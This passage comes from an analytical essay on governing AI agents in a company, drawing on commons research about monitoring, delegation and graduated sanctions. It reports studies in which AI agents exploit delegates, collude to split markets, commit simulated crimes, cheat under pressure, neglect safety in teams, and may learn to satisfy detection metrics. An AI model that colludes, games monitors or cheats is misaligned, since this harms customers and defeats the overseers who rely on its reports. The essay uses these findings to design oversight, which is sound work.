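- L is the number of rounds before anyone can leave. (It has nothing to do with the central limit L in the earlier combining rule.)
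- δ is the chance that the game continues after each round.
- α is the chance that exploiting a delegate leads that delegate to leave.

An agent on its own pays κ per round. As a delegate it pays κ/m and also loses ℓ, so joining is worthwhile if κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ. Rearranging gives the minimum size:

m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

The maximum comes from the centre's temptation. If it exploits one delegate from the first round until the next chance to leave, it expects to gain

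d(1 + δ + … + δᴸ⁻¹) = d(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ)

If the delegate then leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1). The difference is κ/(m(m − 1)) per round, and the centre pays it for the rest of the game. Its expected loss is therefore

αδᴸκ/(m(m − 1)(1 − δ))

The centre does better by behaving well when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ/(d(1 − δᴸ))

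Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, L = 5, δ = 0.99 and α = 1. The minimum group size is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least 3 members. The right-hand side of the last condition is about 48.5, so a group of 7 passes (7 × 6 = 42) but a group of 8 fails (8 × 7 = 56). Groups of 3 to 7 are therefore worth joining and small enough for members' threat to leave to restrain the centre.

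Group size matters because each member becomes less valuable as the group grows. When one of three members leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises from a third to a half, compared with a rise from a seventh to a sixth when one of seven leaves.

If exploitation leads to departure only half the time (α = 0.5), perhaps because delegates often fail to notice it, the right-hand side falls to about 24.3. A group of 5 still passes at 5 × 4 = 20, but a group of 6 fails at 6 × 5 = 30, so the maximum drops from 7 to 5. Doubling the lock-in to 10 rounds also lowers the maximum to 5. If α is zero, no group of any size can restrain its centre this way.

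Larger groups can still exist, and members may even prefer to stay in one that exploits them. The formula also assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, an assumption that mattered a great deal in the simulations.

### Thirty agents that could leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents using the model GPT-6 Luna. Five began with all 30 agents in one group, and five began with independent agents who could volunteer to lead a group or choose to join one. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximize its own total payoff. Exploited delegates always had to leave at the end of the period, though many could later rejoin.

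In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups were of a suitable size, between 3 and 7 members. But the groups kept changing, and some grew to 14 members. Agents joined larger groups to save on the shared cost, centres exploited them, and the groups broke up and formed again.

| | Began as one group | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
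| Share of delegates' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share | −4.4% | 8.1% |

The centres' share can exceed 100% because the delegates as a group ended up worse off than if they had all stayed on their own. But centres would have done well even without exploiting anyone, because they avoid the loss that comes with giving up control. With these settings, an honest centre gets about 83% of the gains in a group of 3 and about 36% in a group of 7. The high exploitation rates are therefore clearer evidence than the shares that the threat of departure failed.

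Replacement explains part of the failure. Luna's centres could often fill the places of members who left, and they mentioned this in some of their explanations for exploiting. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave 1,988 of the centres' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly concerned members returning or new ones arriving, while Luna's concerned the higher costs after members left. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but the reasoning attributed to Sol is sound, because losing a member is no punishment if another soon takes its place.

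### Departments cannot leave

The threat of departure can't keep a company's risk office answerable to the departments under its rules, because a department can't leave the company. The insurer's marketing department, for example, can't join another company's risk office or set up its own, and its managers would lose their jobs if they tried. An individual employee can resign, but that is a drastic response to an approval rule, and the company can usually hire someone else. In the model's terms, α for a department is close to zero, so the maximum group size is 1.

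The nearest equivalent is unapproved AI use, where employees avoid the central rules while staying at the firm by using a tool the company hasn't authorized. For example, a marketer who is tired of waiting for approvals might paste a customer list into a private chatbot account.

This disciplines the centre much less than departure does in the model, where the centre sees the member leave and pays more as a result. The marketer hides what she is doing, so the risk office receives fewer requests. It may even find its work easier, and could mistake the lack of requests for satisfaction, while the customers on the list bear the risk. If the office discovers the evasion, it learns something useful, since people rarely bother to evade a rule that doesn't hinder them. The insurer would probably learn more from a month in which staff can report unapproved tools without penalty than from sending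 a stern reminder of the policy.

Open protest can work better. In February 2026, TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* reported that Amazon's engineers needed approval to use Claude Code for production work, while the company steered them towards its own tool, Kiro. About 1,500 employees endorsed adopting Claude Code in one internal thread, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarizes reporting by Business Insider. Some pointed out that they had to sell customers a tool they couldn't use themselves. Amazon later made Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available to its staff, as Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports. The protest may have contributed, but Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic and had commercial reasons to change course.

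A company can also give units an approved way to leave by offering several agents under the same central limits. If the team that runs one agent sets clumsy defaults, units can switch to another. That puts pressure on those teams, but units can't escape a bad central limit by switching, because it applies to every agent.

### Discretion on loan

Units that can't credibly threaten to leave depend on the centre to respect the discretion it has given them. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued that this discretion is never fully theirs, because a boss can overturn a subordinate's decision at any time and courts won't enforce a promise not to. The firm could permanently give up control of a decision by selling the division that makes it. Otherwise, delegation lasts only while the boss would lose more by breaking the promise than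 by keeping it.

When the centre thinks it knows better in a particular case, it may be tempted to overrule the unit. Doing so may well improve that one decision, but repeated overruling gives the unit less reason to study what its agents need, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The earlier delegation model gives a rough idea of when the promise is credible. In that model, b is the unit's bias towards more autonomy. Compared with one central rule, the best limit with discretion below it saves about 0.054 per decision when b is 0.2, but only 0.009 when b is 0.4. Call this saving V. Suppose the risk office happens to learn the right answer in one case, so that overruling the unit would gain it up to b². The unit then gives up on using its own judgement, and the office is left with one central rule from the next decision onwards. If δ is the chance that the arrangement would otherwise have survived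 from one decision to the next, the office keeps its promise when

b² ≤ δV/(1 − δ)

δ has to be at least 0.43 when b is 0.2, and at least 0.95 when b is 0.4. The promise is therefore most believable where discretion is clearly better than a central rule, and fragile where it is only slightly better. The promise is also weaker if the head of risk expects to change jobs in the spring.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also showed that the boss's information affects the temptation to break the promise. This is awkward for AI agents, because the centre can use their logs to see every decision a unit's agents make, and can change a permission in a few minutes. A risk office that can see every decision will find many it would have made differently.

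The insurer could promise to limit its interference with local overrides. A promise never to interfere wouldn't be believable, and after a serious incident it wouldn't be desirable either. The office might reserve the right to suspend an override immediately if it harms another unit or a customer, but give two weeks' notice of any other change. It could also publish each reversal with its reasons. The head of risk could still break these commitments, but the other units would notice and might trust the office's later promises less. A German works agreement goes further because a court can enforce it, though only on the matters the law covers.

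### Separate rule-makers, same model

Dividing authority among several units should also limit the damage from any one unit's bad judgement, but less so if they all rely on the same AI model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish the number of decision-making centres from the diversity of their behaviour, and warn that formally independent centres may respond to the same situation in the same way. They cite research showing that language models often repeat themselves, and that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions.

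The simulations show that changing the model can change the decisions. Sol and Luna agreed on whether to exploit in 65.7% of cases. That is more than the roughly 53% expected if each had chosen independently at its own rate, but they still disagreed in about a third of cases. The simulations didn't test whether centres running the same model make the same mistakes.

At the insurer, claims, software and marketing might each ask a model to draft their local rules or screen their agents' requests. If three screeners each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same request one time in a thousand. If they are copies that fail on the same requests, that rises to one in ten. The risk office could ask the units to use different models, but even those may share some weaknesses. The office would learn more by giving all three screeners the same dangerous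 requests and counting how many get past every one of them.

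## Who monitors the agents

The risk office can test screeners with requests it already knows are dangerous. Somebody has to check agents' actions to find out what they do in ordinary work, and the findings depend partly on who checks.

### What monitoring does for a commons

In a forest or a fishery, monitoring exposes people who break the rules, which has to happen before anyone can penalize them. It also reassures those who comply that others are doing the same. *The Mode of Communication as a Driver* cites research in which users' ability to monitor one another mattered especially where trust was low. Finally, monitoring shows how much of the resource is left, which users may not know. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports that 46% of people surveyed in the Ugandan villages it studied agreed that it was hard to assess the size of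 their own forest.

At the insurer, each of these jobs needs different information. To catch a marketing agent that emails customers who have opted out, someone has to look at individual emails. To reassure the claims unit, marketing has to share records that claims can check. To find out how close the email domain is to being flagged as a source of spam, the office needs only the total number of emails from all three units, which software can count at almost no cost.

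In the review by Cox and colleagues, accountable monitors had the strongest published link with success, but such links can be misleading. Villagers in India, for example, apparently hired guards for forests that were already in trouble, which made the guards look harmful. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite two other studies that link local enforcement to successful community forestry, but those links could make enforcement look more helpful than it is. *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons*, an analysis of 177 forest user groups, suggests that groups are most likely to organize monitoring where they design the rules themselves, and groups that do both may be unusually good at looking after a forest anyway.

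The risk office could make the same mistake with incident counts. Suppose marketing's agents commit 30 violations in a month and its reviewers find a tenth of them, while claims' agents commit 10 and its reviewers find half. Marketing then reports 3 violations and claims reports 5, so the more careful unit looks worse.

### Trials in six countries

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing at random which communities get monitoring. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) did this in 747 communities for *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*.

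| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
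| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

Purohit explains in a brief with the same title that charities or governments introduced the monitoring, usually through community workshops. They trained local people to monitor the resource and paid them to report on it for at least a year. Other residents then saw the findings on posters or heard them at meetings.

In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring kept it up in every quarter. In Brazil, uptake was much lower and fell over the year. The organizations running the program had a weaker local presence there, and the measuring devices didn't work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021) reports that communities were also less likely to monitor if their leaders or members had trouble coordinating, or if they had other sources of water. A company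 should expect similar variation if it sends every unit the same review form.

Across the six countries, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' knowledge and satisfaction, all by modest amounts. The estimates for single countries are less certain. In Peru, *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (2021) estimates that each community lost 8.4 fewer hectares of tree cover in the first year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19.4 fewer to 2.6 more. In Uganda, the effect on overall forest use was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

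In the Ugandan trial, six residents of each village walked set paths into the forest every month, recorded signs of use such as felled trees and charcoal kilns, and presented the results at a village meeting. Monitoring may have saved about 450 square metres of forest per village near those paths, but an extra 12,600 square metres was lost in less closely monitored areas and beside neighbouring villages.

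That total is partly due to extreme losses beside two villages. When Eisenbarth and colleagues left these out and counted private land around people's homes, the overall effect was close to zero. The evidence that cutting moved is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased. Attitudes to breaking the rules had barely changed, so the researchers tentatively conclude that some villagers cut elsewhere because they feared being caught.

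If reviewers at the insurer check only the letters the claims agent writes, a handler in a hurry might ask a general-purpose assistant to write one instead. The reviewers would find fewer bad letters and conclude that the claims agent had improved. To detect the switch, the office could compare the number of letters customers received with the number in the claims agent's log.

### Five kinds of record

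An organization can build its monitoring from a register, action logs, local review, central audit and incident reports.

| Record | Who sees it | To whom the monitor answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agents and owners | All staff | The risk office | A few minutes per agent each quarter |
| Action logs | The unit and the auditors | Nobody, until someone reads them | Storage, and protecting the customer data in them |
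| Local review | The unit, with a summary for the office | The head of the unit | Hours of the unit's time |
| Central audit | The auditors, then every unit | The head of risk or the board | More time per action, because auditors have to learn the context |
| Incident reports | Every unit, with customers' details removed | The reporter's manager, unless there is a separate route | About an hour each, and some embarrassment |

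The register comes first because nobody can follow up a violation by an agent that has no owner. According to a column in Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, no one clearly owns the risk when companies spread accountability for AI across committees, technical teams and individual discretion. Each entry should therefore name a person or a specific team. It should also list the agent's permissions and local overrides, so that an auditor knows which rules to check against. The office can find unregistered agents, which nobody has agreed to answer for, by comparing the register with the list of credentials the company has issued to software.

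The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should write the log, because the agent's own account of its work may be wrong. The log should include the request, the rule that applied, any human approval and the result, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. A complete log of the claims unit's work would contain medical details, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the claim files.

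Collecting records is much easier than using them. According to *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring*, reports on the environment in many areas "piled up and were rarely used". Logs of agents' actions could easily go unused too.

In a local review, someone in the claims unit reads some of these actions and judges whether they were right. A central auditor checks whether the unit stayed within the company's limits and whether its reviewers missed anything. Incident reports cover what neither of them read, such as a customer's complaint or a mistake that a handler corrected just in time. An employee whose report goes only to her manager has a reason to leave out a mistake that the manager's deadline caused. Letting her report directly to the risk office would help, though she may still expect her manager to guess who filed the report.

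### What a sample can catch

Suppose the claims unit's agents take 10,000 actions a week, 20 of which break a rule. A reviewer needs two minutes per action and has six hours and 40 minutes, enough to check a random 200. Each violation then has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, and the chance that all 20 escape is about

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

That leaves a 33% chance of catching at least one. More generally, if n is the number of actions checked out of N, and k is the number of violations, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

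1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the reviewer would have to check about 1,390 actions, which would take 46 hours. These figures are for a reviewer who recognizes every violation she reads. If she recognizes only half, her chance with 200 actions drops from 33% to 18%. If the week has only one violation, such as a medical record sent to the wrong person, a reviewer who checks 200 actions has a 2% chance of finding it, even if she recognizes every violation she reads.

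She could do better by concentrating on risky actions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions open a medical report or send something to an outsider, and she checks 150 of those and 50 of the rest. If 5 of the 20 violations are among the 500, her chance of catching at least one rises to about 85%. If none are, it drops to 10%. The office should therefore keep part of the sample random across all actions, even after it roughly knows where violations usually happen. Drawing the sample after the week ends would also stop a unit from arranging its riskiest work around the review, which the Ugandan results suggest is a plausible problem.

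Finding one violation is more useful than these percentages suggest, because the office can then search the log for others like it. If an agent sent a letter to a customer's old address, a search for letters whose address doesn't match the customer's current one might find the others in minutes. This makes a complete log worth keeping even though people will never read most of it.

But later review can't bring back a medical record that has left the company, so the company still needs limits and approvals that apply before an agent acts. Past results are also a limited guide, because recent AI models are becoming harder to oversee. When a unit changes its agent's model, the office should review a larger sample for a while rather than rely on the old model's record.

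### Whether local reviewers do better

A claims handler can quickly see that an agent has closed a claim while the customer is still waiting for a decision, whereas a central auditor might need to open the file and phone someone to find out. Local review therefore takes less work per action and probably catches more ordinary mistakes. But the handler may be reluctant to report a shortcut that helps her colleagues meet their targets on time.

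Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues (2023), in *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, tested whether local people or outside officials were better at holding leaders to account. They studied 132 groups of forest users in Ethiopia, each with at most 30 members, that managed their own forest under an agreement with the government. They randomly assigned the groups to four arrangements, one of which was to carry on as before.

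In groups with member monitoring, an elected committee inspected the forest and the accounts. Members then voted anonymously on whether to praise, reprimand or dismiss their leader. In other groups, officials from the government's forest agency made similar checks. The agency then decided whether to dismiss the leader in some of these groups, and whether to reward the leader in others.

| Arrangement | Leader's days on patrol | Ordinary members' days on patrol | Leaders replaced |
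|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 54 | 48 | 1 of 34 |
| Members monitor, may dismiss | 52 | 55 | 6 of 33 |
| Officials monitor, may dismiss | 71 | 66 | 9 of 33 |
| Officials monitor, may reward | 60 | 61 | 2 of 32 |

About two and a half years after the program began, groups whose leaders faced dismissal by officials had around 53% more young, marketable trees per hectare than groups that had carried on as before. Monitoring by members had no statistically significant effect on the trees. Kahsay and colleagues suggest that ordinary members were unwilling to confront powerful leaders, while leaders who feared the agency patrolled more and got others to do the same.

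This is the most relevant trial for deciding who should monitor, but it has weaknesses. The agency that ran the official monitoring also supplied the tree counts. The committees were new, and ones that villagers had built up over years might have worked better. The officials added oversight to groups that still made their own rules, so the result isn't evidence for replacing local management with central management.

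Another large trial raises similar doubts about monitoring from below. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, which surveyed more than 14,000 households about health services, found that a program to encourage citizen monitoring slightly improved treatment but did not improve health. It also found no evidence that citizens' monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment.

Who causes the damage may matter as much as who monitors. In Peru, where outsiders were the main threat to the forest, the estimate favours community monitoring but is very imprecise. In Liberia and Uganda, where residents did the cutting, Kahsay and colleagues note that the trials found no effect on deforestation. Three trials are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that people would guard a forest more eagerly against outsiders than against their neighbours.

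*Moving from Measuring, Reporting, Verification (MRV) of Forest Carbon to Community Mapping*, which draws on pilot projects in Mexico, observes that communities may willingly report spillover damage from their neighbours but are less happy to report damage they cause elsewhere.

At the insurer, claims handlers have little reason to look for trouble in their own agents' shortcuts, but they have good reason to watch marketing's use of the email domain, because their own letters depend on it. The office could give each unit figures on the resources it shares with others and a quick way to question those figures. Each unit would still review the quality of its own agents' work.

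Neither kind of local review protects customers well if misleading them benefits both units. Central auditors should therefore spend most of their time on central limits and on harm to outsiders, and they should report to someone without a sales target. The organization could also copy the Ethiopian agency, which assigned officials to groups at random for each visit so that the officials had less chance to collude with leaders.

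### When each agent does only its own part

The insurer might prefer that agents check one another, since their time is cheaper than a reviewer's. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents met business goals better than a single agent but behaved worse. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then looked for the cause and tested ways to correct it.

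In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program that kept to the budget would miss half the cases.

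The job went either to a single agent or to a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When they saw that it missed sepsis cases, they were also less likely to try to fix it, because the fault often lay outside their part. Averaged over five models, the single agent's advantage was 24.1 points. It dropped to 3.9 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed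 the harm and tried to fix it. They did not assign those behaviours at random, so this is weaker evidence than the gap itself.

In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance page views against misinformation. The gap was smaller, and the same behaviours explained little of it. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

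| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it described what the finished system had to achieve. The lead alone worked very well on the sepsis task, but its gain on the news task was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable.

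Several simpler measures didn't reliably close the gap. Having agents review one another's work was not enough, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety was not enough either, and neither was requiring programmers to take concerns to the manager. The insurer should be wary of a rule that makes safety "everyone's job" and of a review process in which each reviewer sees only one step.

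Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their sepsis score rewards caution rather than good judgement. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score but use four times the budget. The results don't show whether human reviewers would respond the same way, though the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on people.

For a process that crosses several units, the insurer could name one person to answer for the result and write down what that result should be. Suppose a claims agent updates a customer's file, a software agent moves the data and a marketing agent sends an email. Each agent might follow its own rules, yet a bereaved family might still receive an offer of cheaper life insurance. The person in charge should regularly check what customers receive, rather than read three reports that each agent did its part.

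The safety lead in the experiment could change anything in the project, but an agent with that much power over the insurer's live systems would be dangerous if it made a mistake. If the insurer gave this job to an agent, it could limit the agent to reading the records of the whole process and halting the work until a person decides. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with only those powers, so the insurer should try this on a low-risk process first.

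## Graduated sanctions for agents and their owners

Elinor Ostrom's principle of starting with small penalties for breaking rules suits people, who usually remember the first penalty and want to avoid a second. It is less clearly suited to an AI agent, which can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone sends a warning.

### Why commons start with small penalties

A villager who takes too much firewood may have misunderstood the rule, or may have a sick child and a cold house. A small fine is a lenient penalty, but it still shows the offender that someone is watching and shows the neighbours that others don't get away with it. Someone who keeps taking too much probably isn't making a mistake, so the fine goes up. Cox and colleagues found in their review that graduated sanctions were linked with success, though less strongly than most of the other principles.

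*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compared strict penalties with penalties that depended on the offender's history, using a laboratory game in which players shared a resource and penalized one another. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, which makes sense because they become severe only after repeated offenses. The experiment also compared sanction types chosen by players with types imposed by the experimenters, and it gave only partial support to the idea that choosing helps. Abatayo and Lynham had found no benefit from choice alone.

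Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, studied a different kind of graduation in a mathematical model. In their main example, people play in groups of four, and at least three must contribute a tenth of their money or everyone risks losing the rest. Some contributors also pay for an institution that fines those who refuse. A strict fine is always the same, while a graduated one depends on d, the number of members who refuse:

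fine ∝ 1/(1 + e^(−η(d − 1)))

The parameter η sets how sharply the fine rises as more members refuse. If one member refuses, which the group can tolerate, that member pays half the maximum fine. If three refuse and η is 2.5, each pays 99% of the maximum.

When the risk of loss was low, groups reached their target more than three times as often when both fines and enforcement costs were graduated as when both were fixed. Graduating only the fines led more people to contribute, but barely increased the number who paid for enforcement. Several small institutions also did better than one large one, which favours local enforcement.

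The fine in this model depends on the group's behavior rather than one person's record, so the result is better evidence for matching penalties to harm than for forgiving first offences. Couto and colleagues also cite a 2013 model by Shimao and Nakamaru in which strict punishment worked better.

Graduated penalties also need someone willing to impose them. Ghate and Nagendra (2005), in *Role of Monitoring in Institutional Performance*, compared three villages in Maharashtra, India, and surveyed 30 forest plots in each.

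| | Deulgaon | Ranvahi | Markegaon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prompted forest protection | Villagers | A charity | A government program |
| Penalties for villagers | Fairly harsh at first, then higher | Two pardons, then expulsion, but not enforced | Lenient in practice |
| Plots with heavy grazing | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Plots with felled trees | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Plots with fire damage | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Ranvahi's written rules set the mildest graduated sanctions. The charity that helped the village also encouraged leniency, because it had other projects planned there and didn't want to antagonize anyone. Violations increased, and villagers who followed the rules resented those who didn't. In Deulgaon, where even the first fine was large enough to hurt, violations were few and became rarer.

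The penalties may not explain the whole difference. Outsiders felled some of the trees, Markegaon allowed grazing for nine months a year, and Deulgaon's villagers had organized themselves because their forest was already badly damaged. Still, the insurer's risk office could easily end up in the charity's position if it needs marketing's goodwill for another project and overlooks a few violations.

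Graduated sanctions can fail even when they are enforced. In *Decide Your Time*, Visher reports a randomized trial with 400 high-risk probationers, in which a program combining graduated sanctions with other deterrent measures and compulsory abstinence from drugs did no better than standard probation.

### When a penalty outweighs the gain

For someone who cares only about costs and benefits, a penalty deters if its expected cost is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use this condition to design penalties for AI agents. If p is the chance that a violation leads to the penalty, S is the cost of the penalty and G is the gain, then

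pS ≥ G

Suppose marketing saves two hours on each campaign by skipping a required check, and reviewers catch one skipped check in five. To deter this, the penalty has to take at least 2/0.2 = 10 hours of the team's time. A warning that takes half an hour to answer has an expected loss of only six minutes, so it won't deter a team that does the calculation. A suspension that causes 12 hours of extra manual work has an expected loss of 2.4 hours, which is more than the two hours saved. If reviewers caught half the skipped checks, a four-hour penalty would be enough.

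Managers can exploit warnings that carry no penalty. If the insurer gives two warnings before it suspends anyone, a manager can skip checks until the second warning and then start complying. If reviewers detect one violation in five, she can do this for ten campaigns on average, saving 20 hours without penalty. If the warnings expire after a year, she can do it again. Allowing this may be reasonable for the sake of forgiving honest mistakes, but the office can limit it by requiring anyone who gets a warning to search the log for similar cases. The search takes time, and it should turn up some of the violations the reviewers missed.

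A small fee could be worse than a warning. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as the price of doing so. If the insurer charged marketing's budget $50 for each skipped check, marketing might pay the fee and keep skipping checks.

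### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, AI agents ran two competing companies that sold the same two products. The agents aimed to maximize profit, and they often divided the market so that each company dominated one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion, and 90 with escalating penalties. Software first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension of about five rounds.

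Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the simulations without rules, 44.4% of those with the written ban and 5.6% of those with the ladder. The threat alone was not enough, since the software took action in 81 of the 90 simulations and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Each round, the agents also received a notice of their status and how to recover, which may have helped as much as the fines. Because the software detected collusion with much the same measures the researchers used to score it, the agents may partly have learned to satisfy the measures.

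Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, got a less encouraging result from a simulated town of ten agents, all running the same Grok model. The agents could punch, intimidate or steal from one another, and they could burn down buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to a penalty. In half the simulations, chance determined whether a report was proved, at rates that matched Australian police statistics. In the other half, a signed record proved every accurate report.

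| Totals over five simulations | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Penalties | 21 | 36 |
| Penalties followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 | 31 |

One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

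The penalties were also too small. An agent typically gained 80 points of influence from a crime and lost 210 if a report was proven, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected loss would have been 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points, less than the gain. The loss would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than about 38% of crimes, though that might not have deterred Anchor.

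The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain. But the agents also read in their instructions that proof was certain, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues can't tell whether the proof or the announcement caused the drop. They tested only one model, and they helped design the record system that supplied the proof.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if a penalty works mainly when it reduces something the agent is told to pursue. A fine reduced the companies' profit, which was their agents' goal, but a penalty didn't stop Anchor from causing conflict. A claims agent told to close files quickly has no budget or career to lose, so a warning might have very little effect on it.

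Other tests have had mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a Qwen model simulated fewer crimes as punishments became more severe, but its task was to predict crime in different countries, so the result may reflect its predictions about people rather than how it would behave itself. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that letting agents punish one another lowered final contributions to a shared pot in four of nine models, whereas the same option raises contributions among people. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), reminding DeepSeek and Qwen models that they could be caught had no effect, although they mentioned deterrence more often than the other models when they refused to cheat.

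Criticism may even do harm. In the same study, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated, although this result was exploratory. The insurer should therefore be careful about trying to shame an agent by listing past offences in its instructions.

### The agent, its owner and its unit

The insurer can restrict an agent without changing its goals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists ways to do this, such as removing an agent's tools, cutting its access to shared memory, confining it to low-value work, or excluding it temporarily or permanently. If the mail software rejects a marketing agent's credential, the agent can't send email with that credential, whatever its goals are.

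How the company withdraws a permission can still affect what the agent does next. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that, in 18 of 21 comparisons, they took a risky path more often when the normal one had failed permanently than when they could wait for it to recover. An agent that loses access to email should therefore have a safe alternative, such as leaving the draft for a person to send. The office should also close other routes to the same harm, because in one of the simulated towns, agents that had used up their allowance for intimidation started punching instead.

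Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can make a small change to a penalized agent and release it as a new one with a clean record. At the insurer, a marketer could do this accidentally by copying an old agent's instructions into a new one. The record of violations should therefore be tied to the owner and the instructions as well as the agent's name.

Owners are people or teams, so the deterrence condition applies much better to them than to agents. They may lose time, bonuses or the right to run agents without supervision. But owners can't foresee everything a model will do, and if the company punishes them for every surprise, they may stop using agents or stop registering them. It would be fairer to penalize owners for what they control, such as ignoring a warning, skipping a test or running an unregistered agent.

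A unit can lose discretion. If several of marketing's agents break the same rule, or if marketing's local override made the violation possible, the risk office can cancel the override and return the unit to the central default. This affects colleagues who did nothing wrong, so it makes little sense when one owner's carelessness caused the violation.

Penalties for units can also discourage honest review. If each reported violation counts against a unit, its reviewers will learn to look less carefully. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by forgiving whoever comes forward first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel, as Idowu and colleagues recount. The insurer could likewise leave a violation off a unit's record if the unit reports it before an auditor finds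 it, and if the unit fixes the cause.

### Testing a ladder at the insurer

Suppose the risk office adopts a simple ladder and counts how often reviewers catch an agent breaking the same rule within three months.

| Detection | Agent | Owner | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Keeps working | Receives a warning, fixes the cause and searches the log for similar cases | Sees the warning |
| Second | Keeps working | Explains in writing why the fix failed | Can't loosen any more rules for this agent |
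| Third | Loses access to its tools | Shows on test cases that the new fix works | Returns to the central default for that action |

This looks reasonable, and for a person it might be. But if reviewers detect one violation in five, they need five violations on average for each detection. The expected number by the third detection is

3/0.2 = 15

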